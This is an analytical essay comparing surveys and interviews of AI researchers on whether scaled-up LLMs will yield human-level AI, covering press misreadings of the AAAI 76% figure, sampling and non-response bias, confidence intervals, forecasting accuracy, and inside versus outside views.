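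Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that adding a handcrafted symbolic element is probably a mistake. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that researchers have repeatedly built human insights into their programs, and that methods relying on search, learning and more computing power have then overtaken them. This argument is strongest against hand-written knowledge, and its implications are less clear for a system like AlphaGo, in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves. Sutton could count that as search and learning, while Scientific American describes it as a neural network improving a symbolic algorithm.

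Other parts of the survey suggest that many doubters want better neural networks rather than a return to logic. AAAI listed six ways of making AI more factual, and new neural network architectures got the most support, with 73% calling research on them important or very important. New architectures also came first for making AI trustworthy, with 77%. Respondents may want this research without expecting it to lead to AGI, but their answers suggest that the community hasn't given up on neural networks. In written comments on AI agents, many respondents preferred modular systems in which LLMs play a part but don't dominate, which is close to what David Krueger described to McLean.

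### What the press made of the 76%

AAAI asked about "scaling up current AI approaches", which reporters rephrased in several ways. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the result as a share of all 475 participants and says they were asked about scaling up LLMs. eWeek's *Billions of Dollars Wasted?* reports that 76% of AI researchers dismiss AGI as unrealistic with existing transformer-based technologies, but its headline omits that condition. Gizmodo says hundreds of researchers think the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way.

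| Source | What the researchers are said to doubt |
|---|---|
| AAAI's question | That scaling up current AI approaches will yield AGI |
| The Decoder, article | That scaling existing AI systems will produce AGI |
| The Decoder, headline | That language models will achieve AGI |
| Live Science | That scaling up LLMs will achieve AGI |
| eWeek, article | That AGI is realistic with transformer-based technologies |
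| eWeek, headline | That AGI is realistic |
| Gizmodo | That the field is pursuing AGI in the right way |

Replacing "current AI approaches" with "LLMs" does less damage than one might think. LLMs are one of the current approaches, so if scaling up LLMs yields AGI, then scaling up current approaches has yielded AGI. Therefore:

P(scaling LLMs yields AGI) ≤ P(scaling current approaches yields AGI)

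Anyone who thinks the second is unlikely should think the first is at least as unlikely. Live Science therefore attributes to respondents a view they didn't state but that follows from what they said.

Leaving out "scaling up" is much worse, because a respondent could doubt that a bigger version of the models of 2024 would reach AGI but still expect another transformer-based system to do so, such as an LLM with a new kind of memory, a lot of reinforcement learning and good scaffolding. The words "dead end" are also misleading, because a method that isn't enough by itself may still supply most of the final system.

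### The 76% and the seven safety researchers

Safety researchers and the wider community may disagree less than they appear to when the 76% is compared with McLean's split of seven to four in favour of a scaled-up LLM with tweaks. The seven didn't expect scaling alone to be enough, so all of them might have answered "unlikely" to AAAI's question if they had read it literally.

McLean's question also takes for granted that someone will build HLAI, and AAAI's doesn't. A person who doubts that AGI will arrive at all should doubt that scaling will produce it:

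P(scaling yields AGI) = P(AGI arrives) × P(scaling was enough, given that AGI arrives)

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives within whatever period they have in mind. If it does, they think there is a 15% chance that it comes from pure scaling, 50% from an LLM with tweaks and 35% from something else. They would tell McLean that they expect an LLM with tweaks. Their probability that pure scaling yields AGI is 0.6 × 0.15, or 9%, which is "very unlikely" on AI Impacts' scale. Even if they read "scaling up current AI approaches" broadly enough to include the tweaks, the probability is 0.6 × 0.65, or 39%, which is still "unlikely".

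Wording could therefore explain the whole gap in principle. We can roughly estimate how much it does explain using the Cybernews poll of October 2026, in which 52.4% of 103 researchers thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. If the two surveys had sampled the same people, and everyone who thought a breakthrough was necessary also doubted scaling, about 24% would think that scaling isn't enough but that ordinary improvements to existing methods might be. That is roughly the position of McLean's seven. Another 24% didn't call scaling unlikely to succeed. Together they make 48%, compared with the 64% of McLean's eleven classified interviewees who expected an LLM with tweaks.

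On this estimate, the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points (64% against 24%) to 16. The estimate is crude because some of the people in between may have had no opinion, or may expect existing methods other than LLMs to succeed. The remaining 16 points also mean very little with only eleven interviewees. Even if McLean had picked them at random, the 95% confidence interval around their 64% would run from about 31% to 89%.

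Even so, there is probably some real disagreement, and the best evidence for it is the answers to the question on symbolic techniques. The few interviewees who discussed this with McLean mostly expected some kind of neural network. Someone who thinks at least half of the techniques must be symbolic would be unlikely to call the result an LLM with tweaks. The disagreement may depend more on where people work than on whether they study safety. Academics were more doubtful than staff of frontier companies in the interviews by Field and colleagues, and most of AAAI's respondents were academics.

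The two communities also share some reasons. Stuart Russell, who helped organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes from input to output without looping back. A short program with a loop can check whether a list of any length is in alphabetical order, but a circuit without loops must grow with every extra item. Russell thinks circuits therefore need to be enormous to represent many concepts even approximately, and that this is why they need so much data and still have gaps.

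Ryan Greenblatt had a similar limit in mind when he told McLean to expect recurrent models, though written-out reasoning already avoids part of that limit. One of them might consider a transformer with an internal loop a tweak, while the other might consider it a new approach.

### Answers from before the systems of 2026

According to Live Science, some respondents to the AAAI survey cited the fact that GPT-5 had not been released as a sign that scaling had stalled. That evidence soon became outdated, as OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

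The drop from 76% in the AAAI survey to 52.4% in the Cybernews poll could mean that researchers became more confident in existing methods between the two surveys. It could equally come from differences in the samples or the questions, since believing that a fundamental breakthrough is needed is a stronger position than doubting that scaling is enough. The estimate above attributes the whole drop to wording. If part of it reflects a change in views, wording explains less of the gap between AAAI's respondents and McLean's, and the two groups were further apart in early 2025 than the estimate implies. AAAI could check whether views have changed by asking its members the same question again.

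Even then, it would need to define "current AI approaches". The AAAI panel listed reasoning models and hybrids of neural and symbolic methods as research that was addressing the weaknesses of LLMs. A respondent who agreed with the panel could regard the reasoning models of 2026 as a departure from the approaches of 2024, and keep their original answer even if those models succeeded.

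## Whom to ask: breadth of opinion against seniority

McLean chose his 17 interviewees for what they could contribute, which makes them a purposive sample, although he calls them "pseudo-randomly selected". His four criteria (variety of opinion, variety of background, seniority and ease of reach) can conflict. Senior people in a small field may have worked together for years, so choosing them can reduce the variety of opinion. The people who are easiest to reach tend to belong to the interviewer's own circle.

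The 17 came from 14 organisations.

| Type of employer | Number | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 5 | Alex Turner, Neel Nanda and Noah Siegel (Google DeepMind), Evan Hubinger (Anthropic), Richard Ngo (OpenAI) |
| Other research organisations | 5 | Adam Gleave and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (FAR AI), Ryan Greenblatt (Redwood Research), Nora Belrose (EleutherAI), Ben Cottier (Epoch AI) |
| Universities | 3 | Daniel Filan (Centre for Human-Compatible AI), David Krueger (Cambridge), Gillian Hadfield (Toronto) |
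| Funding, teaching and campaigning | 3 | Ajeya Cotra (Open Philanthropy), Jamie Bernardi (BlueDot Impact), Holly Elmore (Pause AI) |
| Government | 1 | Ole Jorgensen (UK AI Safety Institute, which he joined after the interview) |

"Senior" is a loose term here. Nanda ran a research team and Hadfield was a professor of law and strategic management, but Filan was still a PhD candidate, as was Siegel, who also worked at DeepMind. About 11 of the 17 did technical work, judging by their job descriptions.

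FAR AI paid for the project and employed two of the interviewees. Gleave, its chief executive, also commented on drafts. There is little sign that these ties affected the answers on form, since Gleave gave two of the main arguments against expecting a scaled-up LLM.

Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential safety organisation, took part. McLean approached several of its staff, but none was available. He considers this a particular problem because many of the 17 interviewees criticised MIRI, and he had little chance to include its side. If two people from MIRI had taken part and both had expected something very different from an LLM, the split on form would have been seven to six instead of seven to four.

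Everyone McLean approached also accepted, at least to some extent, that AI is an existential risk. This probably skewed the answers towards LLMs, because someone who thinks today's methods will soon reach human level has more reason to worry about AI, and so to join the field, than someone who thinks those methods are a dead end.

### The dispute over the sample

One reader objected that the vast majority of the 17 interviewees worked for leading AI companies, for Open Philanthropy (a foundation that funds many safety groups), or for its grantees and close allies. The reader thought this group is generally more optimistic than MIRI and similar groups. The reader also thought the sample had too many technical researchers, who tend to be more hopeful about technical solutions and to prefer experiments to theory.

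Only six of the 17 fit the description by employer, five at companies and one at Open Philanthropy. The rest of the claim depends on who counts as a close grantee, which the same reader admitted is hard to define because one group might get 5% of its money from the foundation while another gets nearly all of it and shares an office with the foundation's staff.

Other readers replied that McLean had already said in the introduction that the sample wasn't necessarily representative and that MIRI was missing. One of them also doubted that "representative sample" has a definite meaning here, since a critic who uses the phrase may only mean that the sample included too few people with a promising worldview. This reader thought that a project like McLean's should simply choose people at its own discretion and say so.

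That seems a sensible policy, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because readers will still treat "seven of the 17" as a measure of the field. "Representative" has a clear meaning once someone defines the population, such as everyone who published a paper on AI safety in 2023, but AI safety has no agreed membership. Including policy staff and campaigners, rather than only technical researchers, would change the population and perhaps the answer.

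Including too many company staff would probably skew answers about the form of HLAI towards the LLM, since Field and colleagues found that researchers at frontier companies were more confident than academics in a continuous path from current methods. McLean's preference for varied opinions may have had the opposite effect, by overrepresenting dissenters. He does seem to have found people who disagree. When he asked about past mistakes, some interviewees wanted the field to be less theoretical and less extreme, while others wanted it to be more independent of the leading AI companies.

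### How the choice of people sets the result

Imagine a field in which 20% of researchers are senior. Of the senior researchers, 80% expect the first HLAI to be an LLM. Of everyone else, 50% do. The share in the whole field is then:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56

A random sample will give 56% on average, and a sample of only senior people will give 80%. If senior people make up a share s of the sample, the expected result is 0.5 + 0.3s, so the interviewer can get anything from 50% to 80% by choosing how many senior people to invite.

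An interviewer who wants variety might instead pick one expert from each school of thought. Suppose there are four schools, which expect an LLM, a new neural architecture, a neural-symbolic hybrid and a brain emulation. The LLM then gets 25% of the answers, even if 95% of researchers expect one. If the interviewer splits the hybrid camp into two schools, the LLM's share falls to 20%. The result depends on how many schools the interviewer counts, not on how many researchers belong to each.

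| Sample from the same invented field | Share expecting an LLM |
|---|---|
| Random | 56% |
| Half senior | 65% |
| All senior | 80% |
| One seat for each of four schools | 25% |

The random sample is best for finding out what the field believes. If senior people forecast more accurately, which is a separate question, the all-senior sample would be better for predicting what will happen. Choosing one person from each school of thought is the way to hear every argument with the fewest participants.

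An interviewer who knows that 20% of the field is senior can correct for inviting too many senior people. With eight senior interviewees and nine others, the interviewer would weight the senior group's result by 0.2 and the other group's by 0.8. The estimate would then average 56%, as it would for a random sample. It would be slightly less precise, with a typical error of about 14 percentage points against 12 for a random sample of 17, because only nine people would represent 80% of the field. McLean's results can't be corrected this way because nobody knows what share of the AI safety field is senior. He also selected interviewees for seniority, variety and convenience in unknown proportions.

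### What 17 interviews can bear

Even a random sample of 17 would often miss minority views. If a share p of the field holds a view, the chance that none of n randomly chosen people holds it is:

(1 − p)^n

If 10% of the field holds a view, the chance that none of 17 interviewees holds it is 0.9^17, or about one in six. McLean classified only 11 people on the form of HLAI, which raises that chance to nearly one in three.

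| Share of the field holding the view | Chance that 17 people miss it | Chance that 11 people miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 57% |
| 10% | 17% | 31% |
| 20% | 2% | 9% |

To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one person from the 10% group, an interviewer would need 29 random interviews.

Counts of opinion are even less reliable. Seven of the 11 classified interviewees, or 64%, expected an LLM with tweaks. If a sample of n people gives a share q, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) puts the share in the whole field, with 95% confidence, between:

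(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For seven of 11, this gives a range of roughly 35% to 85%. The earlier range of 31% to 89% comes from a more cautious formula. Under either, the LLM could be anything from a minority opinion to an overwhelming favourite. If the field were evenly split, 11 random people would still favour the LLM by seven to four or more about 27% of the time. Narrowing the margin to ten percentage points on either side would take around 90 people. These figures all assume random selection, so the real uncertainty is greater.

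Interviews are much better for collecting arguments, because one person is enough to make an argument. Greenblatt's point about reasoning without words, for example, would be just as good or bad if ten others had made it too.

Qualitative researchers often continue until new interviews stop adding themes, which they call saturation. The point at which this happens depends mainly on how common the themes are. If person after person mentions theme i with probability p_i, the expected number of new themes in interview n is the sum over all themes of:

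p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1)

Suppose a field has ten common themes that 40% of people would each mention, and ten rare ones that 5% would each mention. After 17 interviews, the interviewer will have heard practically all the common themes but only about six of the rare ones. The next interview then has about a 20% chance of adding a new theme, so about half the time the next three will add none. The interviewer could easily conclude that the list was complete when about four themes were still missing.

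An interviewer who chooses people for variety of opinion can look for someone who holds a rare view they know about, instead of hoping to meet one by chance. This doesn't help with views the interviewer has never heard of, and the right people may not be available, as with MIRI.

### Large surveys and the people who don't answer

AI Impacts tries to avoid choosing people by writing to everyone who published at certain venues in a given year, so the sample depends on who replies. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a response rate of 21% for the 2016 survey. The rate fell to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

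A 15% response rate isn't bad for a survey of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. Based on that analysis, the expected rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would be only about 10%. In its FAQ, AI Impacts compares its survey with a more recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of 4%.

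In principle, the 85% who didn't respond could bias the results even more than the people who skipped AAAI's themes. For example, 61% of respondents doubted that users in 2028 would know the true reasons for AI systems' choices. Among everyone contacted, the share could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. Such extremes are very unlikely, but ruling out smaller biases requires some evidence about the people who didn't answer.

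The 2023 team looked for that evidence in public records, comparing random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, citations, year of starting a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common.

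Differences like these matter less than they might seem to. If a group makes up a share w of the field and a share w′ of the respondents, and its members are d percentage points more likely to hold an opinion than everyone else, the result is off by:

(w′ − w) × d

In the invented field, senior people are 20% of the population. If they responded at 69% of the average rate, they would be 13.8% of the sample. They are 30 percentage points more likely than the others to expect the first human-level AI to be an LLM, so the measured share of people who expect this would be 54% instead of 56%.

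It's harder to check whether people chose not to respond because of their opinions. AI Impacts describes the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people who are worried about AI or putting off those who aren't. In 2023, about 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished it. AI safety researchers are probably over-represented, as a handful wrote to check that like-minded colleagues had received an invitation. They can't be a large share of respondents, though, because only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. A small informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions.

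Respondents who had barely thought about those impacts gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the median for all respondents. This is good evidence that enthusiasts aren't responsible for the 5%. It's weaker evidence that they didn't skew the answers to other questions, since someone might be indifferent to extinction risk and still have strong feelings about neural networks.

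The choice of venues may matter more than the response rate for a question about form. Four of the six venues are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, the International Conference on Machine Learning, the International Conference on Learning Representations and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Specialists in logic are less likely to publish there, so the sample for a question about neural and symbolic AI would favour the neural side.

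Some evidence suggests that forecast dates don't depend much on which venue the respondents are drawn from. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares its respondents from two machine-learning conferences with those in a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which asked an almost identical question. The machine-learning respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2057, Walsh's AI experts by 2061 and his roboticists by 2065. But the 2017 paper warns that such groups could differ on topics other than dates, and the form of human-level AI is an obvious candidate.

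A hand-picked panel avoids the problem of venues, but some of the people invited still don't take part. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their opinions. Its organisers found only 32 people with suitable expertise, and 15 took part. The 17 who didn't included seven academics, while both government experts took part. The paper suggests that more successful researchers may have been slightly less likely to participate, which would help explain why respondents and non-respondents differed in their number of citations. Anyone who wants senior people therefore has to make a special effort to recruit them.

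### The most-cited authors and the students

Müller and Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, a group they describe as senior, older than the average academic and disproportionately American. They told these researchers that the survey would reflect the field's actual views only if nearly everybody replied, and asked even those who thought it futile to respond. Only 29 of the 100 did, compared with 65% of participants in the AGI conferences, who had met the organisers and were already interested in the subject.

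The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at Müller and Bostrom's earlier conference, refused to answer their questionnaire because he considered it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away for the same reason, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 17 of them from the most-cited group, and pressed them by personal e-mail. Three then answered. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than that group's median, the opposite of what Müller and Bostrom had feared. But the other 25 still refused or ignored the request, and may well have included the firmest sceptics.

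The overall result depends a lot on who replied. Participants in the AGI conferences gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The median for all respondents was also 2040, because the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies.

Müller and Bostrom's four groups favoured much the same approaches, except for brain emulation. This is the most direct evidence on whether seniority affects opinions about form, and it suggests the effect is small. However, with 29 people, the margin of error on a figure like the 40% who chose neural networks is about 18 percentage points either way, so the comparison could have missed a fairly large difference.

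The AAAI survey, at the other extreme, was open to the whole community, and roughly 20% of its respondents were students. It found that 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches will yield AGI, and leaving out the students would still leave a large majority. If students were also 20% of those who answered that question, the share of doubters among the others was between 70% (if every student was doubtful) and 95% (if no student was).

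### Whether senior people forecast better

Seniority seems to make little difference to the dates people predict. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, neither citation count nor years in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. If senior and junior researchers give about the same dates, interviewing only senior ones can't make the combined date much more accurate. The comparison was small, with 36 to 65 people in each quarter of the sample, so it might have missed a difference of several years.

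Where someone studied seems to matter more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive 11 years earlier than other respondents did. None of McLean's 17 experts worked for an Asian organisation.

Opinions about risk vary slightly with experience.

| Respondents in 2023 | Share giving at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
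|---|---|
| Everyone | 58% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 55% |
| At least 10 years in their current field | 51% |
| At least 20 years in their current field | 48% |

How often respondents are cited has little bearing on how worried they are, but those who have spent a long time in one field are a little less worried. They may have seen earlier excitement about AI come to nothing, or they may be slower to notice that things have changed. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither citations nor years in a field have been shown to improve forecasts.

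The 2023 team cites work by Philip Tetlock and by Savage and colleagues in which experts forecast their own subjects poorly. Its own respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, though the team still considers them among the people best placed to make educated guesses. The respondents, all published authors, expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could develop mathematical theorems worth publishing. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 make that order less plausible, although mathematicians have yet to judge most of them.

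A group can also forecast better than its members do. If x_i is each person's forecast, c is the average forecast and θ is the true value, then:

(c − θ)² = average of (x_i − θ)² − average of (x_i − c)²

The error of a group's average forecast depends on how wrong its members are individually and on how much they disagree. Suppose three senior researchers predict human-level AI in 2050, 2051 and 2052, three junior ones predict 2020, 2045 and 2061, and it arrives in 2040. The junior researchers are worse individually, with an average error of about 15 years against 11, but their average forecast of 2042 is only 2 years off, while the senior researchers' average of 2051 is 11 years off.

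This argument for breadth works only if people make different mistakes. If everyone expects an LLM because LLMs are in fashion, or because a few leading figures do, asking more people won't remove the error.

Epoch AI checked how well a mostly junior group had answered short-term questions. The 421 people had made forecasts for the end of 2025 in a survey run by the publication AI Digest, which found most of them through social media and its newsletter. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less, so at most 15% of the whole group had more than five years. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

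| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
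| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts of test scores are impressive, especially for FrontierMath, where the score rose twentyfold. Some forecasters had help, because OpenAI's o3 had already raised that score to 24% by the time the survey organisers updated their figures. The group did much worse on revenue, which was nearly double the forecast, and on public concern, which it overestimated by a factor of about three. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on questions about the wider world.

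The exercise shows that people without long careers can forecast AI benchmarks well a year ahead, but not that they do so better than senior researchers, because no senior group answered the same questions. Ajeya Cotra, one of McLean's 17, came third, but one person's result could easily be luck. The median of 421 forecasts also benefits from averaging, so a typical member of the group probably did worse than the table suggests.

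Predicting the form of the first HLAI is more like predicting revenue and public concern than predicting benchmark scores, because there are no past scores to extrapolate. Even accurate benchmark predictions are weak evidence of who is right over a longer period. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

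## Inside view and outside view

McLean asked his interviewees to answer from their own internal model of the world and to avoid deferring to other people, which he called "their inside view so to speak". The phrase comes from research on planning, where the alternative to the inside view is to look at how similar projects turned out, not to consider what other people think. Someone who follows McLean's instruction literally can therefore still use statistics about the past, while someone who takes "inside view" in its original sense would leave them out.

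### The curriculum committee

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of information a forecaster can use. Singular information is about the case at hand, and distributional information is about the outcomes of similar cases. When a publisher estimates the sales of a new novel, its author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional information. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

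Planners use the inside view when they estimate how long a building will take. The building will be finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. Each problem is unlikely, so the planner ignores it, but if there are ten independent problems with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one is 65%. The planner can instead take the outside view and ask how long such buildings usually take, which avoids having to foresee what will go wrong.

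Kahneman's own example dates from 1976, when he was on a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a complete draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, what had happened to other teams that had reached the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had given up, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

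Kahneman and Dan Lovallo published the story in 1993 in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which argues that the inside view makes forecasts over-optimistic by tying them to plans and scenarios. The LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the passage. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, a later retelling, Kahneman adds that Fox's written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. Fox knew the history of the other teams but hadn't connected it with his forecast until Kahneman asked. A survey question might prompt AI researchers, most of whom know something about the history of their field, to make the same connection.

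Kahneman also calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke, which shouldn't count as evidence for the method. His more general argument for the method is that if you choose the similar cases well, you can use their outcomes to get a rough range of what to expect.

The method doesn't require throwing away the expert's own impression. Kahneman and Tversky recommend starting from the average of the similar cases and moving part of the way towards the impression:

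estimate = average + ρ × (impression − average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and the results. If books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000, and ρ is about 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800. If ρ is 0, the editor's impression doesn't help predict sales, and the estimate should be 4,000. The procedure was a suggestion, and nobody had systematically tested it.

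Kahneman and Tversky's procedure for correcting forecasts is hard to apply to the form of the first human-level AI (HLAI). The form isn't a number, so there is no average to adjust a forecast towards. Nobody can estimate ρ, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, because nobody has ever forecast the form of a first HLAI and then seen the outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accept that some problems are practically unique, such as when researchers will find a cure for leukaemia, and that experts then have only singular information, which is information about the case itself. The form of the first HLAI may well be such a problem, although people who follow the history of AI can at least look at what happened to earlier methods.

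### What AI writers mean by the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo noticed that people interested in AI were using "outside view" to mean many different things. His *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists seven general uses, including extrapolating a trend, averaging the results of several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting a conclusion because it sounds like science fiction. Two other uses on the list matter much more for surveys. One is the original meaning, forecasting from a set of similar past cases, which he calls reference class forecasting. The other is deferring to a large group of people, for instance by adopting the result of an expert survey.

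He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved reference classes, and worried that people trusted the other methods because reference classes had a good reputation. The story of Kahneman's curriculum team supports his complaint. It gives a reason to ask what happened to similar teams, but no reason to trust a majority, since the majority of the team was wrong.

Kokotajlo's list of things that people call the inside view also includes deferring to a few people they particularly trust. An interviewee could therefore repeat one admired colleague's opinion and sincerely call it an inside view. McLean's fuller wording rules this out, since he asked people not to defer to others at all.

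Kokotajlo wanted people to stop using both terms and say exactly what they mean. One reviewer of his post thought this went much too far, because people misuse plenty of useful words and the distinction had often improved the reviewer's own judgement. Another reader still found the terms helpful for separating arguments about patterns from arguments about mechanisms. This is reasonable in conversation, where anyone can ask what the speaker means, but people answering a questionnaire can't ask, so two respondents told to "take the outside view" might do completely different things.

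The part of this distinction that concerns other people has clearer terms. *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defines an independent impression as what you would believe if you ignored the fact that others disagree with you. It can draw on their reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold the belief. An all-things-considered belief also gives weight to what others think and how good their judgement seems. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction in a post about epistemic modesty, using the terms "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

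An independent impression can rest on base rates, so the two distinctions cut across each other.

| Main evidence | Independent impression | All-things-considered view |
|---|---|---|
| How LLMs work | "LLMs can't reason well without words, so I expect a new architecture" | "I'd expect a new architecture, but most people I respect expect an LLM, so I'll go with that" |
| What happened to earlier methods | "Earlier methods gave way to new ones, so this one probably will too" | "Earlier methods gave way, but my colleagues think this time is different, so I'm undecided" |

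Both answers in the middle column fit McLean's instruction. But he said he wanted an internal model and an inside view, and some interviewees may have taken this as a request for arguments about how LLMs work.

### Why ask people not to defer

Suppose ten researchers have to say whether the first HLAI will be an LLM or something else. One of them is famous and gives the LLM 80%. The other nine would each give it 30% if they relied on their own reasoning. Based on these independent impressions, nine of the ten researchers favour "something else", and the average probability of an LLM is 35%.

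If each of the nine gives equal weight to their own reasoning and to the famous researcher's opinion, they all report 55%. All ten now favour the LLM, and the average rises to 57.5%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The famous researcher's opinion counts once in their own answer and half in each of the other nine, so it has the weight of 5.5 of the ten answers. A reader who gives this apparent consensus extra weight counts the same opinion yet again.

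Aird wants to keep independent impressions separate to avoid information cascades, in which people adopt an opinion because others hold it and so make it look better supported to the next person. The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* similarly considers people who believe that the experts are probably right but whose own original reasoning still seems correct to them. It argues that such inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate. Kahneman likewise recommends collecting each person's judgement confidentially before any discussion.

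AI safety may need protection against deference more than most fields. When McLean asked interviewees what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, "not enough independent thought" was one of the more common themes. If the interviewees who said this were right, a survey that allowed deference would mostly have measured the opinions of a few influential people.

However, independent answers can all contain the same mistake. The members of Kahneman's team wrote down their estimates privately, and every estimate was far too optimistic because each person had reasoned in the same way from the same two finished chapters. The base rate would have corrected this mistake, but an interviewee might leave it out after hearing the words "inside view".

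Surveys that ask for independent impressions also collect opinions that respondents may not act on. Aird's independent impression, for example, is that an unrecoverable dystopia may be more likely than human extinction and deserves more attention. Few people who have thought hard about such risks agree, so he gives the idea less weight when he makes decisions about research and his career. A safety researcher might similarly expect the first human-level AI to use a new architecture, but study LLMs because most colleagues think LLMs will reach human level. A funder who wanted to know why the field studies LLMs would learn more from that researcher's all-things-considered view.

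One reader suggested to Aird that people should act on their independent impressions after all. If everybody did, the field would divide its work among the possibilities roughly in proportion to its opinions, whereas people who all share one combined view might crowd into the most likely scenario. Aird replied that people also differ in what they are good at, so Alice may be the best person to work on Bob's priority, and Bob on hers. He thought a community could avoid crowding by keeping track of its uncertainty and deliberately dividing up the work. His reply seems right for a field that coordinates well, but the reader's worry is serious if everyone simply chooses the most promising topic.

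Deferring can also make an individual's answer more accurate. Another reader pointed out that it isn't worth checking your doctor's reasoning before taking medicine for a minor ailment. McLean's 17 included a professor of law and a campaigner, who could reasonably trust other people about neural network architectures. If they are told not to defer, their answers can't draw on what they know about who is worth listening to.

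On balance, McLean's instruction suits interviews that aim to collect arguments, because an interviewee who defers to others has no new argument to offer. It suits a forecast less well. A survey could avoid choosing between the two views by asking everyone for their inside view first and then their outside view.

### Whether people can follow the instruction

Ole Jorgensen, one of the 17, thought people defer without realising it. If so, asking them not to defer may achieve little, because they will sincerely report someone else's opinion as their own. A researcher's understanding of LLMs comes largely from other people's papers and conversations with colleagues, who also influence which objections seem worth taking seriously. Two of Aird's readers doubted that anyone could keep the two kinds of belief separate for long.

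Kahneman and Tversky give another reason for doubt. They compare errors of judgement to visual illusions, which remain compelling even when you know about them. In the studies they cite, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity, but the true value typically fell outside those ranges more than 25% of the time. Warning people about this and urging them to widen their ranges helped little. This research was about overconfidence, and people may find it easier to stop deferring, but it shows that a simple warning isn't always enough.

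The consequences for a small sample could be large. If the errors of any two people in a group of n have a correlation of r, and everyone's errors are equally large, the group's average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the opinions of 17 people are uncorrelated, they are equivalent to 17 independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to about four, and with 0.5, to slightly less than two. Nobody knows the correlation among McLean's interviewees, and some of it would come from shared training and evidence even if none of them deferred to the others.

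An interviewer can check for deference by asking for reasons. Aird's definition allows people to adopt an argument they heard from someone else, as long as the argument itself persuades them. Ryan Greenblatt could explain why he thought a transformative model might need to reason without words, so he was not just reporting what his colleagues believed. But people are also good at finding reasons for opinions they have already absorbed.

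Asking for both views is a weaker check. Someone who gives the LLM 40% on their own reasoning and 55% overall knows they are deferring. Someone who says 55% both times may agree with their colleagues or be unable to tell the two views apart. A researcher could learn more by showing a random half of the respondents how other people answered, then asking everyone for an independent impression. If the half who saw the other answers gave impressions closer to those answers than the rest did, the instruction wouldn't be working. McLean's interviews weren't designed to test this, and he says he didn't control for framing effects.

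### A base rate for paradigms

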